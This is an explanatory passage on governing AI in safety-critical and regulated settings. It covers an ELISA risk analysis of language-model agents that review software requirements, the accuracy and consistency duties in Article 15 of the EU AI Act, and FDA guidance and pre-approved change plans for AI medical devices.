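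Engineers can still use AI while developing such systems. ELISA's *Applying AI to safety critical product development* (2026) analyses the risks of a tool in which language-model agents review software requirements. It classes malformed output files as deterministic errors that interface checks can prevent. It classes missed defects and false alarms as non-deterministic, and relies on workflow guardrails and later development stages to catch them. This limits the harm only if the later stages don't depend on the tool's verdict.

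The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its main duties for many high-risk systems, including logging, do not apply yet. Article 15 will require those systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Providers will have to state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The article sets no numerical threshold and does not require identical outputs. A system could comply even if its wording varied, as long as its error rate stayed acceptably low. Repeating the same wrong answer might still breach the article. These duties may not cover the bank's fraud work, because the Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts those that detect financial fraud.

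In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance recommending that makers of medical devices that use AI report statistical evidence of performance, including confidence intervals and results for different groups of patients. FDA guidance is not binding, even in its final form. A 2022 federal law lets the agency approve planned changes to a device in advance. The maker describes what it may change and how it will test each change. Once the plan is approved, the maker can update the device within those limits, but a significant change outside them generally needs a new review.
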